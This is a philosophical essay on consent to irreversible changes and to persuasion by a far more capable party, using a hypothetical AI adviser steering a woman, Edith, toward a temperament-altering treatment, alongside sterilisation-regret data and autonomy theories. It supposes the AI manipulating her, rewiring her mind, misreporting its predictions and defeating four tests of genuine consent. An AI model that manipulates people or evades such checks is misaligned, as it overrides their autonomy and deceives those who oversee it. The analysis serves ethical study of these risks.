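Edith can refuse the treatment this year and accept it next year, but once she accepts it, she can't undo it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of building on a wild area to show that waiting has value when a choice is irreversible. Someone who expects to learn more should be slower to do anything permanent, even if they don't mind taking risks.

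### The value of waiting

Suppose the treatment has a 70% chance of making Edith's life 20 points better and a 30% chance of making it 30 points worse. If she has to decide today, refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5, so she should accept. Now suppose that a reversible trial, costing her 2 points in time and discomfort, would show which outcome she would get. She would go ahead only if the trial went well, so waiting is worth

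0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 − 2 = 12

The trial leaves Edith 7 points better off, even though the treatment itself is no better than before. Without the trial, the risk of a bad outcome lowers her result by 9 points on average. The trial removes that risk but lowers her result by 2 points. If the treatment were easy to undo, she wouldn't need a separate trial, because she could take it and stop if it went badly.

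Real trials are less informative. If this one gave the right answer only 80% of the time, Edith would sometimes turn down a treatment that suited her and sometimes accept one that didn't. Waiting would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 − 2 = 7.4. If the trial were right less than about 70% of the time, she would do better to decide without it.

A trial can also alter the person who judges it. After a month, Edith might be too placid to mind what she had lost. Suppose she would approve of every good result and half of those she would now call bad. Waiting would then be worth 14 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 30 − 2 = 7.5. If she would approve of every result, waiting would be worth only 3, because she would lose 2 points by waiting and learn nothing.

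| What Edith does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accepts today | 5 |
| Has a perfect trial first | 12 |
| Has a trial that is right 80% of the time | 7.4 |
| Has a trial after which she approves of half the bad results | 7.5 |
| Has a trial after which she approves of everything | 3 |

Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise whole societies to avoid making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them, and to give people a good opportunity to reflect first.

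### How often people regret a permanent operation

Sterilisation provides unusually good evidence about regret because it is common, usually permanent, and does not change a woman's values, so she can still say she regrets it. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST) followed 11,232 women who had the operation between 1978 and 1987. According to *Poststerilization regret* (1999), the chance of expressing regret within 14 years was 20.3% for women who were 30 or younger at the time and 5.9% for older women. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, found the same pattern.

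Among the younger women, regret was 22.3% for those who had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth and 8.3% for those who had it at least eight years after. Regret was lowest, at 6.3%, for women who had never given birth. Doctors may have turned away childless women unless they were very determined, so this figure might not apply to every childless woman who asks for the operation.

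Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, found the opposite in national surveys. Between 2006 and 2019, childless women were much more likely than mothers to want the operation reversed. But fewer than 1% of the sterilised women in the sample were childless, so this result depends on very few people.

The overall share of women who wanted a reversal fell from 26.8% in 2006–2010 to 21.3% in 2022–2023. Nearly all of the fall was among women who said they would "probably" want one. The share who definitely wanted one hardly changed, going from 13.8% to 13.5%. At least 17% of the answers were missing in every round of the survey, so none of these figures is precise.

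*Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age* (Danvers and Evans, 2022) counted women as regretting sterilisation only if they definitely wanted a reversal or had already had one. Of women sterilised between 21 and 30, 12.6% regretted it, compared with 6.7% of those sterilised later. After adjusting for other factors, the study found that only a woman's age at the interview made a significant difference, with older women reporting less regret. Some may have come to terms with the operation, and others may have passed the age at which they would have wanted another child.

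A trial would probably prevent little of this regret, because it can show people what a change is like but is much less useful for predicting what else will happen in their lives. A woman of 26 can use a long-acting contraceptive for a year and find that she likes not having to worry about pregnancy, but she can't learn from this whether she will want a baby at 34 with a new partner.

A doctor who refused the operation to every woman aged 30 or younger would prevent the regret, but would also turn away about four women who wouldn't have regretted it for each one who would, based on the CREST figures. Danvers and Evans conclude that age alone must not be a barrier.

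### A thirty-day wait

The United States makes some women wait instead. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for a woman's sterilisation only if she is at least 21 and signed a consent form at least 30 days earlier. KFF's *Sterilization or Permanent Contraception as a Family Planning Method* (2025) explains that the wait is cut to 72 hours after a premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery. On the form, which is in the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the woman confirms that she can change her mind at any time without losing benefits. Her consent expires after 180 days.

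The form dates from 1976, when Americans were learning that doctors had sterilised women without their consent. Many of the victims were poor, disabled, in prison, or Black, Latina or Indigenous. The wait is a sensible response to that history, since a doctor who pressures a woman into signing during labour can't operate the next morning. It would also help Edith, because her adviser couldn't act on consent it got on one bad evening.

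But the wait also stops women who are sure. About half of these operations take place during the hospital stay for a birth. In a full-term pregnancy, a woman on Medicaid has to sign the form between about the fourteenth week and the thirty-sixth, because a form signed earlier would expire before her due date. She also needs prenatal care to get the form. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* suggests this as one reason poorer women and women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get an operation they want.

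Godcharles, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, examined a year of births at one Philadelphia hospital. Of the 223 women who asked for sterilisation, 91 went home without it. The share was 46% among women on Medicaid and 32% among those with commercial insurance, who don't face the federal wait. The wait may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why so many commercially insured women also went without. Other common obstacles include a lack of available operating rooms and medical problems such as anaemia.

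At least 19 of the 91 women had the operation within a year. Five of the 70 women the researchers could follow became pregnant again in that time, about the same rate as among women who had never asked for sterilisation. The risk may be greater over a longer period. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study in which 17% of high-risk patients who couldn't get the operation became pregnant within 27 months. *Suggestions for political reparations for reproductive abuses against Black women* cites estimates that removing Medicaid's rules would increase access by more than 30%.

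Extra time also doesn't guarantee understanding. Chiang and colleagues mention a study in which 34% of people who had reviewed the federal form still thought the operation was reversible. The regret figures don't show whether the wait prevents regret either, because they don't compare similar women who did and didn't have to wait.

The rule has lasted anyway. In December 2025 the Oklahoma Health Care Authority (2025) proposed dropping the form for non-elective sterilisations but keeping the form and the 30-day wait for elective ones. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) wants patients to have unimpeded access to sterilisation. But ACOG's *Permanent Contraception* (2024) says it is unclear how to write a policy that prevents coercion without blocking care that people want.

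### One lapse in a thousand years

Waiting periods are meant for people who might agree to something permanent on a bad day. Yudkowsky points out that even if such days are rare, a long life can include many of them. His example is John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which adults can ask machines far more intelligent than themselves for almost any change to their own minds. The law lets people harm themselves, and nobody may cure them by force. On the day he comes of age, the hero, Phaethon, tells his father that an adult can't be free to succeed without also being free to make mistakes. His father answers that an adult can destroy his own memory, judgment or free will in one rash moment.

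Suppose someone has a 0.1% chance each year of a lapse that leads to permanent damage. Over sixty adult years, the chance of at least one such lapse is about 6%. Over 1,000 years, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the risk below 5% over 1,000 years, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.005%.

This assumes that everyone is equally prone to lapses. If half of all people never lapsed and the other half had a 0.2% chance each year, the average yearly risk would start out the same, but only about 43% of people would harm themselves within a thousand years. People might also become more careful with age. Even so, a small yearly risk of permanent harm becomes serious over a long enough life.

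Yudkowsky objects to a superior mind giving people dangerous powers that they could not have acquired without it, which he calls a devil's offer. He doesn't object to people harming themselves by their own efforts. Withholding such powers would be like gravity, which keeps people from floating off into space. Nobody considers gravity oppressive, and people can still leave Earth if they work hard enough to build a spaceship.

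Yudkowsky proposes that people may use a dangerous power only if they could build it themselves. Someone who wanted to edit their own brain would have to learn neuroscience first. For the most dangerous changes, they might have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, without textbooks. He hopes that anyone clever enough to make such a change would also be clever enough to decide against it.

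Robin Hanson objected that being able to recreate a power from scratch isn't a particularly strong sign that someone will use it well. A brilliant neuroscientist may be lonely, vain or depressed. Another reader observed that it is easier to learn how to make a change than how to repair one that has gone wrong. A third pointed out that some people might need to become more intelligent before they could learn enough to pass the test, but the test would forbid that.

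The test works better as a delay than as a measure of wisdom. Nobody can learn neuroscience in one bad evening, and Edith's adviser couldn't learn it for her. But the test would give the most freedom to the most talented people, and a forty-year-old schoolteacher would probably never qualify, however carefully she had thought about her temper.

### Waits, trials and small steps

A waiting period is a much milder delay, and it can be very effective against short lapses. Suppose a change requires a second yes a month after the first, and someone who has lapsed has only a 1% chance of being in a lapse a month later. The yearly risk then falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and the risk over a thousand years from 63% to about 1%.

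This works much less well if the lapse is a long depression, or if someone can bring on another lapse when the month is up. Suppose Edith would say yes on 20% of evenings, and an independent person asks her on three evenings chosen at random and far apart. If she had to say yes each time, she would pass only 0.8% of the time. A woman who wanted the treatment on 95% of evenings would pass 86% of the time, and could try again if she failed. If the adviser chose the evenings, Edith would pass every time. So who chooses the dates may matter more than how long the wait is.

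Some changes can't be made temporarily, but where a trial is possible, it needs similar care. When someone changes a computer's screen resolution, the computer often restores the old setting after a few seconds unless they confirm the new one, in case they can no longer see the screen well enough to change it back. A trial of placidity would need an even stricter rule, because Edith might confirm the change merely out of placidity. She should return to her old temperament automatically and decide some weeks later whether to make the change permanent.

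Small steps can be harder to refuse than a large one because they seem safer when a person can stop after any of them. Gandhi earlier refused a pill that would make him want to kill. In a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, someone offers him a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. One pill would hardly change him, and he could give the money to charity, so he might reasonably decide to take five and stop.

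By the time Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, he has already taken five. He cares slightly less about peace than he did originally, and may think that another five would do no harm. If each version of him accepts a further loss of five points, Gandhi will eventually become a murderer, though no version agreed to more than a small change.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should set a limit before he takes the first pill. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills. This may stop him at the limit, but only if he still cares about his possessions and the friend can't be persuaded to ignore the instructions.

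Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner turned the idea into a short story. The devil offers a Gandhi-like teacher a trillion dollars for a fifth of his goodness, and the teacher accepts because he could do so much good with the money. The next offer would bring him less money and turn five strangers into mass murderers, but by now it seems fair to him. He realises what is happening and asks a student to remind him to refuse the next deal if it is even worse. Then he accepts the second one. The devil next offers ten million dollars and a yacht for ten more murderers. The teacher is tempted, but he looks to his student, who shakes their head, and he refuses.

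The student's advice works only because the teacher still trusts his students more than he wants the yacht. It also comes too late for the five strangers. For a real series of changes, it would be safer to set the limit before the first step and let someone else enforce it.

### Protectors, saved states and guardrails

People in Wright's novel can sign a contract that lets an enforcer of their choice use force, if necessary, to keep them from addictions and harmful changes to their own minds. Hanson therefore doubted that momentary weakness was such a one-sided problem, since one moment is also enough to set up protection against all later lapses. An enforcer can also deal with situations nobody anticipated, which a fixed list of forbidden changes can't.

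But people can sign a contract like this on a bad day too. If Edith could dismiss her protector whenever she liked, the adviser would persuade her to do that first. If she could never dismiss her protector, she would have made another irreversible choice and given someone lasting power over her. One compromise is a notice period, like the one Andrea has with Bob, who holds the keys to her alcohol cupboard and returns them only after twenty-four hours' notice. Edith could dismiss her protector after, say, six months' notice. She would still have to trust the protector in the meantime, which raises the same regress as guardian AIs.

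A digital mind might be able to use an earlier version of itself as the protector. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting saved states (stored earlier versions that can be run again) observe the effects of a mental change and then approve or veto it. This would suit Gandhi's case well, because the version that has taken five pills sees little wrong with a sixth, but the original would compare the result with himself. A recently saved state would be less useful because most of the change in its values would already have happened.

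But a saved state sees the new life only from outside, and it judges by the old values. The workaholic father from the previous section would veto the therapy that made him devoted to his children. Edith at sixteen might veto half of what she has come to care about since. Someone also has to run the saved state and decide what to show it, and they could pick a flattering selection or restart it until it approved.

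Enforcing the earlier version's veto may be harder still. Restoring that version would mean destroying the later one, which might have new friends and work and might beg to continue. A veto within a week would avoid most of this, but many of the change's effects would not show by then.

Restrictions could instead become stricter as the possible damage increased. Someone might only have to read a warning before dulling an embarrassing memory, but face a year of interviews before giving up grief. Changes that would make a person a danger to everyone could be banned. These graded guardrails would leave people free to make most changes, but someone would have to decide how harmful each change was, and Edith's family might disagree about hers.

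Grading changes by how hard they are to undo would avoid some of that dispute. But someone could still make a large change in twenty small steps unless the rules counted the total change from where they started. Obstacles also deter people less when they have help. Edith's adviser could fill in her forms and rehearse the interviews with her, while a woman with no adviser might give up on a treatment she had wanted for years.

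### The case for letting people change

Safeguards like these restrict what some people see as a basic right. In *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, Anders Sandberg defends morphological freedom, the right to modify one's body or leave it unmodified. He derives it from the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness, because someone who doesn't control their own body can easily lose both. It is a negative right, so other people must not interfere, but they don't have to help. By itself, it would protect Edith from anyone who tried to stop her from having the treatment or force her to have it, but it wouldn't oblige a clinic to provide it.

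Sandberg also argues that we need people to explore new ways of living. Some may be extremely good, but nobody can know how good without trying them, partly because their value depends on how they feel to the person living them. This is a strong objection to always waiting, because if everyone waited for more evidence, there would never be any. Edith can ask people who have had the treatment only because they didn't wait for someone else to go first.

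The right has limits even for Sandberg, who accepts the usual requirements of capacity, informed consent and not harming others. People should also take sensible precautions when they experiment on themselves. But Sandberg thinks we don't yet know all the moral limits and will have to discover some by trying things. That is reasonable for someone who implants a magnet in a finger to sense magnetic fields, but riskier for a change of motives, because the person who tries it may no longer be able to tell us it was a mistake.

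People may restrain themselves more than critics expect. Sandberg mentions a survey by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin in which students were much less willing to enhance traits they considered central to who they were. A society that permitted radical changes might therefore see fewer of them than its laws allowed. But this reluctance may give less protection to a person whose adviser knows how to make a change seem minor.

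The argument for waiting also assumes that refusing keeps the choice open, which isn't always true. A woman who doesn't get sterilised may have a child she didn't want, and someone with a fatal illness may die while waiting. Edith's son is sixteen and may leave home in two years. If she waits five years to be sure, she may still be able to have the treatment, but she can't go back and give him a calmer childhood.

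In the earlier calculation, waiting for a perfect trial was worth 12 points only if the treatment would still be available and useful afterwards. If there is a chance c that it won't be, waiting is worth 14 × (1 − c) − 2, which is less than the 5 points from accepting today once c is above 50%. So the value of waiting justifies delay only when the later choice is likely to remain open, and people who want to make others wait should have to show that it will.

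### Consent that nobody can take back

Some people would like to give up the chance to change their minds. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) describes Jessica, who was about to swing off a cliff on a rope. She had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she couldn't make herself jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and she was glad afterwards. Sun argues that Clayton still wronged her, because people must always be able to withdraw consent to what others do to their bodies.

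One of Sun's reasons is that Jessica couldn't have known enough beforehand. She might have learned everything about the swing, but she couldn't know how frightened she would feel. Sun's other reason is bodily integrity. We experience the world through our bodies, and Sun thinks this gives us a claim to control what happens to them, even when we are too upset to think clearly. Jessica had no authority to take that protection away from her later self.

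The philosopher Tom Dougherty thinks that someone has to be in a sound state of mind to withdraw consent. If a patient agrees to an operation without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop because of the pain, Dougherty thinks the surgeon may carry on. Sun replies that pain and fear are good reasons for withdrawing consent. Sun also argues that it should be easier to withdraw consent than to give it, because failing to touch someone who had agreed is usually a smaller wrong than touching someone who hadn't. This second argument is weaker once the operation has begun, since stopping halfway could kill the patient.

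Sun thinks it is sometimes right to refuse what a distressed person asks. A woman might tell her family to put her in hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, and then plead with them not to do it. They should still get her help, but Sun thinks they have reason to feel guilty, because part of what they did to her was wrong. An appointed protector who used force would be in the same position. The earlier contract might help justify the force, but the later protests would still matter.

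None of this rules out irreversible changes. A woman can validly consent to sterilisation as long as she can back out until the surgeon begins, a right stated on the Medicaid form. On Sun's view, Edith could also back out at the clinic door, even if she had signed a promise not to and the adviser insisted that she wasn't herself that morning.

After Edith's treatment, Sun and Dougherty would probably agree that nobody may force the antidote on her. Dougherty imagines sirens whose song calmly and permanently changes what Odysseus wants without driving him mad. If he then asks his crew to untie him from the mast, Dougherty thinks they must, because otherwise they would be holding a rational man against his will. Edith would be just as rational, so her refusal of the antidote would count too.

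John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that we should generally let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, so Mill thinks respect for liberty gives us no reason to uphold the sale. Sandberg, writing about morphological freedom, similarly says that the more demanding theories of autonomy don't entitle people to destroy their own autonomy.

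Mill's argument doesn't apply to every permanent choice. A sterilised woman has lost one important option, but she can still run her own life. A treatment that made a worker obey his employer in everything would be much closer to slavery, even if he had asked for it. Edith's treatment is between these two, because she would still make her own decisions, but without some of the feelings that might have led her to reconsider the treatment.

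The difference between Mill and Sun matters when motives are self-protecting. Suppose a man agrees to become a slave and to take a drug that will make him content with slavery. On Sun's view, he can withdraw his consent to what his master does to him at any time, but after taking the drug he will never want to. Mill's argument gives us a reason to reject the bargain on the day the man makes it, whether or not he ever complains.

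## Whether consent given to a much stronger party can count

Suppose Edith is as well placed to decide as anyone could be. She is a mature adult with all four abilities that assessors look for, she has heard an accurate account of the treatment, and a month has passed since she first said yes. But she said yes partly because a far more capable adviser knew how to get her agreement. Whether that agreement gives the adviser permission depends on why consent matters.

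Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) bases the power of consent on autonomy, as Renzo does, but distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on something. Non-alienation is having it settled by your own values and deep commitments. The two usually go together, but if you lock a weak-willed dieter's fridge, his life may fit his values better even though you have taken away his last word on what he eats. Edith has the last word, because the adviser won't treat her unless she says yes, but her yes may not come from her own values.

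### Present harmony or past causes

On structural theories, a wish is someone's own if it fits with the rest of what they want now. In Harry Frankfurt's version, people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to give in to that craving, in which case smoking it isn't fully autonomous. For Frankfurt, someone who is wholeheartedly behind a desire acts freely on it, wherever it came from. In a review of Alfred Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents*, Wenzel quotes Frankfurt's remark that for moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way".

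Historical theories say that the way a person came to have a desire matters. In John Christman's early version, the test is whether she would endorse how the desire arose if she reflected on it. Mele argues that some histories remove a person's responsibility for an action, however well it fits her present desires. In one of his cases, Sally has always been kind and Chuck always cruel. Someone alters Sally's mind overnight so that she wakes with values like Chuck's, and she does something terrible that day. Mele thinks Sally isn't to blame, though Chuck would be for the same act.

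The adviser could make Edith want the treatment by secretly rewiring her brain one night, so that she wakes up wanting to be placid and has no reservations about it. Or it could talk with her for three years until she reaches exactly the same state of mind. A purely structural theory has to treat these cases alike, because her desires are the same in both.

It seems wrong to count the rewired Edith's consent. Mele's argument is about responsibility, which Enoch separates from the autonomy that gives consent its force, but the case against her consent looks at least as strong. If it counted, a right to refuse wouldn't protect anyone from a party that could rewire them first. Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could say the altered Sally doesn't really identify with her new desires, because she isn't herself that day. But this reply compares her with the person she used to be, so it makes her history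 relevant again.

The slow conversation is a harder case for historical theories. Everyone's values come partly from other people, so, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out, autonomy can't require people to create their values from nothing. A theory therefore has to say which influences are acceptable. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, rules out influences that bypass a person's reasoning. How an influence physically reaches someone matters less than whether she can question it. A device could send information straight into her brain and still let her think it over. A chemist's perfume that made everyone fall in love with him would act through the ordinary sense of smell but give people no such chance.

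By this standard, the three years of conversation were better than the rewiring, because Edith could question each of the adviser's remarks, while the rewired Edith had no chance to question anything. But the conversation was not as good as ordinary discussion with a friend, because Edith didn't know the adviser's reasons for choosing its remarks and so couldn't question them.

To apply Christman's test, we would tell Edith how the adviser chose its remarks, then see whether she still accepts the way her wish arose. This is useful if the adviser hasn't prepared her for the news. If it has spent part of the three years teaching her to admire its methods, her approval means little. We could instead ask what she would have thought before the conversations began, but the earlier Edith might also have rejected opinions she later formed for good reasons.

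### Wishes shaped by unfair circumstances

People can also come to want something because nothing better is available. Jon Elster's standard example of such adaptive preferences is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Enoch adds that the fox's preference is adaptive only if the fox comes to think he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could reach them, which isn't true of a fox who simply looks for other food.

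A more serious example, based on reports by the philosopher Serene Khader, is a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Suppose she wholeheartedly approves. On a structural theory, her choice is fully autonomous. Enoch thinks her lack of inner protest shows how deep the oppression goes. Frankfurt's defenders could reply that if no part of her objects, there is no self whose autonomy the arrangement violates. Enoch finds that conclusion depressing and thinks we should accept it only if there is no better theory.

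Her case is also difficult for historical theories that avoid moral judgments, because nobody need have coerced or tricked her. Mele and Christman discuss influences that prevent reflection altogether, but in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2025) doubts that victims of oppression in such examples usually lose the ability to reflect.

Enoch's solution is that a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it, whatever the preference's content. If a woman goes hungry out of love in a society that doesn't expect it of her, her choice could be fully her own. But if someone uses unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences are still less autonomous. So the adviser couldn't defend itself just by showing that placidity is good for Edith.

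The injustice also has to shape the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks you in a room with a piano for years, you may come to love playing it, and Enoch doesn't think the kidnapping makes that love any less yours. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

Suppose Edith's headteacher punishes women, but not men, for losing their tempers. If years of this have made her think that a good woman never gets angry, her wish for a treatment to make her placid is partly a product of injustice. If she would rather keep her temper but needs the job, she is making a reasonable choice between bad options. Refusing her the treatment would then take away her best option and leave the school as it was. Asking her whether she would still want the treatment if the headteacher left would help show which is true.

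Enoch's account has less clear implications for the adviser. Its steering makes her wish less autonomous only if the steering was unjust, and Enoch warns that we can't define the injustice as the loss of autonomy we are trying to explain. If the adviser read her diary without permission, we can point to that as a separate wrong. If it only talked to her very skilfully, we first have to show that people have a right not to be steered that way, which brings back the dispute about why manipulation is wrong.

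Enoch allows that people can make such a preference their own. They might have to understand what was wrong with its origins and then endorse it anyway, for reasons that the same injustice didn't produce. This suggests a remedy for Edith, in which someone else explains to her what the adviser did, keeps the adviser away from her for a year and then asks her again.

### Minds made to agree

With digital minds, a stronger party could choose who it asks as well as how it asks. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could be copied to form a huge exploited underclass. Suppose an employer offers terrible terms to 1,000 digital minds and only one accepts. If the employer copies that mind until there are a million, the acceptance rate rises from 0.1% to 99.9%, even though the 999 that refused still refuse.

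The compliant mind may have formed its wishes freely, so its consent may satisfy both structural and historical theories. Consent usually protects workers because an employer who offers terrible terms finds few takers and has to improve them. That protection is lost if compliant minds accept the terms anyway. Bostrom and Shulman still think that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it, but they don't think such consent is always enough.

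They also think that designing an AI's motives isn't generally wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be. In favour of this view, anyone who creates a mind has to give it some motives or a way of acquiring them, and a new mind has no earlier values to override. Mele's theory is compatible with this view. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020) explains that the theory only rules out certain histories and doesn't require any particular one, so a mind created fully formed might be responsible for what it does. Mele is undecided about a harder case, in which a powerful being creates an embryo so that the resulting man will commit a particular crime thirty years later.

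Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose makers designed it to want to plunge into the sun and send back data. Sun Probe knows this, is delighted about it and regards the mission as its free choice. Some philosophers defend creating willing servants. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect, and its makers were wrong to create it that way. Another objection is that its makers may have given it no real chance to reflect on its values and change them.

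Sun Probe's enthusiasm, like the contentment of any mind designed to be content, is poor evidence that the mission is good for it. This doesn't make its consent void, but anyone defending the mission needs another reason to think it acceptable.

Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a digital mind that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers' brains. The company tests her in staged situations. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also makes her new values feel authentic to her and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. If asked afterwards, Emma would probably say that she was happy with her work.

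Emma's agreement can't justify what the company did to produce it, because the process had to begin before she could agree to it. Bradley and Saad call this a start-up problem and describe three others. Her consent can't be informed, because the company has to deceive her to test her. The process mainly benefits other people, so it requires stronger evidence of consent, just as donating a kidney to a stranger requires stronger evidence than a routine operation. And her mind changes so much that agreeing at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next. Bradley and Saad don't conclude that it's impossible to create such a mind ethically.

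The start-up problem is easier to solve for someone who already exists. A gambler who asks a therapist to help him lose interest in gambling makes that request before his motives change. Edith could have asked the adviser at the start to help her become calmer. She never did, so the adviser can't point to an earlier request.

### Agreeing to what one can't understand

So far, we have assumed that the adviser could tell Edith accurately what she was agreeing to. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that a far superior mind could always do this. Such a mind would probably have options that no human has thought of and that our concepts hardly fit. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants.

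In one story, the humans get such satisfaction from killing anteaters to protect the colonies that they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. If the ants understood this, they would prefer to have no humans around, but they have no concept of an anteater farm. In another story, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure the council's question means anything, because ants that could understand the offer would be very different from ants.

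A patient who knows no pharmacology can validly consent to taking a drug because her doctor can tell her what matters to her, such as whether she will be in pain or able to walk. If she doubts the doctor, she can ask another one and look at what happened to earlier patients. Trusting a far superior mind could be just as reasonable if it had a good record on questions that people could check, but that record would be weaker evidence about a change whose results nobody else can describe.

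Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance doesn't make a decision any less autonomous. Even if that is right, a choice can be entirely someone's own and still not permit what the other party does. Someone who lends you a car to go shopping hasn't agreed to let you race it. Similarly, if ants could agree to have humans kill anteaters, they wouldn't have thereby agreed to anteater farms.

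Conitzer also considers a smaller gap, in which an AI understands each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still play a useful part in decisions, with a lot of effort and help, but Conitzer doubts that AI would stop at that level.

Edith can understand her treatment because she knows what anger and grief are, even if she can't imagine life without them. It would be different if the adviser offered to replace her grief with a state that no human has ever had and that it couldn't describe in human terms. She could tell it to use its own judgment, but she wouldn't know even roughly what she was allowing. Patients also let surgeons deal with whatever they find during an operation, but they know roughly what surgeons do and what they are trying to achieve.

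### Four tests of a yes

Even when the weaker party understands the offer, we need a way to tell whether the answer is their own. A sufficiently capable adviser could get around each of the following tests, although they all seem reasonable.

| Would Edith still agree... | How the adviser could arrange for her to pass |
|---|---|
| if someone had presented the treatment honestly in other ways? | Test her on ten presentations that differ only in their wording |
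| after hearing a capable opponent? | Suggest an opponent whose arguments it has already taught her to answer |
| if the adviser didn't care what she said? | Give up its fee but keep its opinion about what is good for her |
| if she could object or go back later? | Leave her a way back but remove her wish to use it |

Edith fails the first test because she would refuse on the morning after the requiem. A truly indifferent adviser could pick a presentation at random and so no longer control her answer. But if only a few presentations would get a yes, her answer would depend mainly on luck, so indifference isn't enough by itself. If she would say yes to nearly any presentation, who chose it and why would matter much less.

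A capable opponent would help if it told Edith what the adviser left out. But an opponent that could match the adviser would also be much more capable than she is, and could steer her towards refusing. Her answer might then show only which of them was more persuasive. Her answer would be more convincing if it stayed the same whichever of them spoke last.

Later recourse is the least useful of these tests for Edith, because she wouldn't want the antidote once she was placid. It would help only if she had a trial that ended automatically.

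It is also hard to find out what Edith would have said in other circumstances. Nobody can ask her the question in forty different ways, because each conversation would affect the next. The adviser is best able to predict her answers, but it has a reason to misreport them. An independent examiner who could check its predictions would bring back the guardian's regress.

The rewired Edith raises a deeper problem, because she would pass all four tests. She would say yes however the question was presented and whoever argued against the change, whether or not the adviser cared about her answer and whether or not she could go back. The tests can detect that an adviser has tailored its question to her, but not that it has altered her so that she would agree.

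To detect that, we would have to look at Edith's past, preferably at evidence the adviser couldn't have influenced. If she had asked a doctor for something similar ten years before she met the adviser, that would count strongly in favour of her consent. The lack of such evidence shouldn't automatically count against her consent, since people often learn to want good things from someone wiser. A student may never have wanted to play the cello until a teacher played it for her. But the student can give it up whenever she likes, so we don't need to be nearly as sure that the wish is her own as we do with Edith.

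### What a wiser Edith would say

We could avoid some of these difficulties by asking what Edith would agree to if she were calm, fully informed and had plenty of time to think. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch uses the distinction between sovereignty (having the last word) and non-alienation (living in line with one's own values) to defend the view that such hypothetical consent can matter morally. What someone would agree to may show that an act fits her values, which is especially useful when she is unconscious, but it doesn't give her the last word. Edith is awake, so the adviser still has to ask her.

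There may also be no single answer to what an ideal Edith would choose. Suppose one imaginary Edith spends a year with families who are glad of the treatment, then a year with people who can no longer mourn their dead. Another does the same in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information, but the first might accept the treatment and the second refuse it. We can't tell from the facts alone which of them is the ideal Edith.

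We could let the real Edith choose how to idealise herself, but she may be just as torn about that, and the adviser could steer this choice too. If we let an ideal Edith choose, we first have to decide which Edith is ideal. We can't justify a procedure by the approval of the person it produces either, because an idealisation that made Edith placid might well produce someone who thought placidity was needed to see the question clearly.

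Giving the ideal Edith more information creates another difficulty, because if she knew everything the adviser knows, she might be more like the adviser than like Edith. Conitzer's council has the same problem with its imaginary ants. Conitzer thinks that if the council decided simply to maximise the ants' pleasure, the decision would reflect its own view of what is good for them more than the ants' wishes.

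Hypothetical consent is most useful when many different idealised versions of a person agree. If nearly every plausible version of Edith would refuse a treatment, the adviser has a strong reason not to offer it. If nearly all would accept, the treatment probably fits her values, though she can still turn it down. If they disagree, an adviser that picks one version to follow is making the decision for her.

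### Where the two sides part

People who think consent can be enough, even when the other party is far more capable, can appeal to sovereignty. Edith is competent and the decision is about her own life, so it seems insulting to tell her that her yes doesn't count. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk given at Oxford, reports that ordinary people treat consent as valid if the person is able to decide autonomously, even if the decision itself is irrational or inauthentic. Popular opinion can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a stricter standard would invalidate a lot of consent that most people accept.

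Cassinadri cites Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel's suggestion that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify interfering with a mind. In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar raises the more basic doubt that people's wishes may not be real enough to be what we should respect. If they aren't, Kumar's best guess is that continuing dialogue and an inclusive community matter more.

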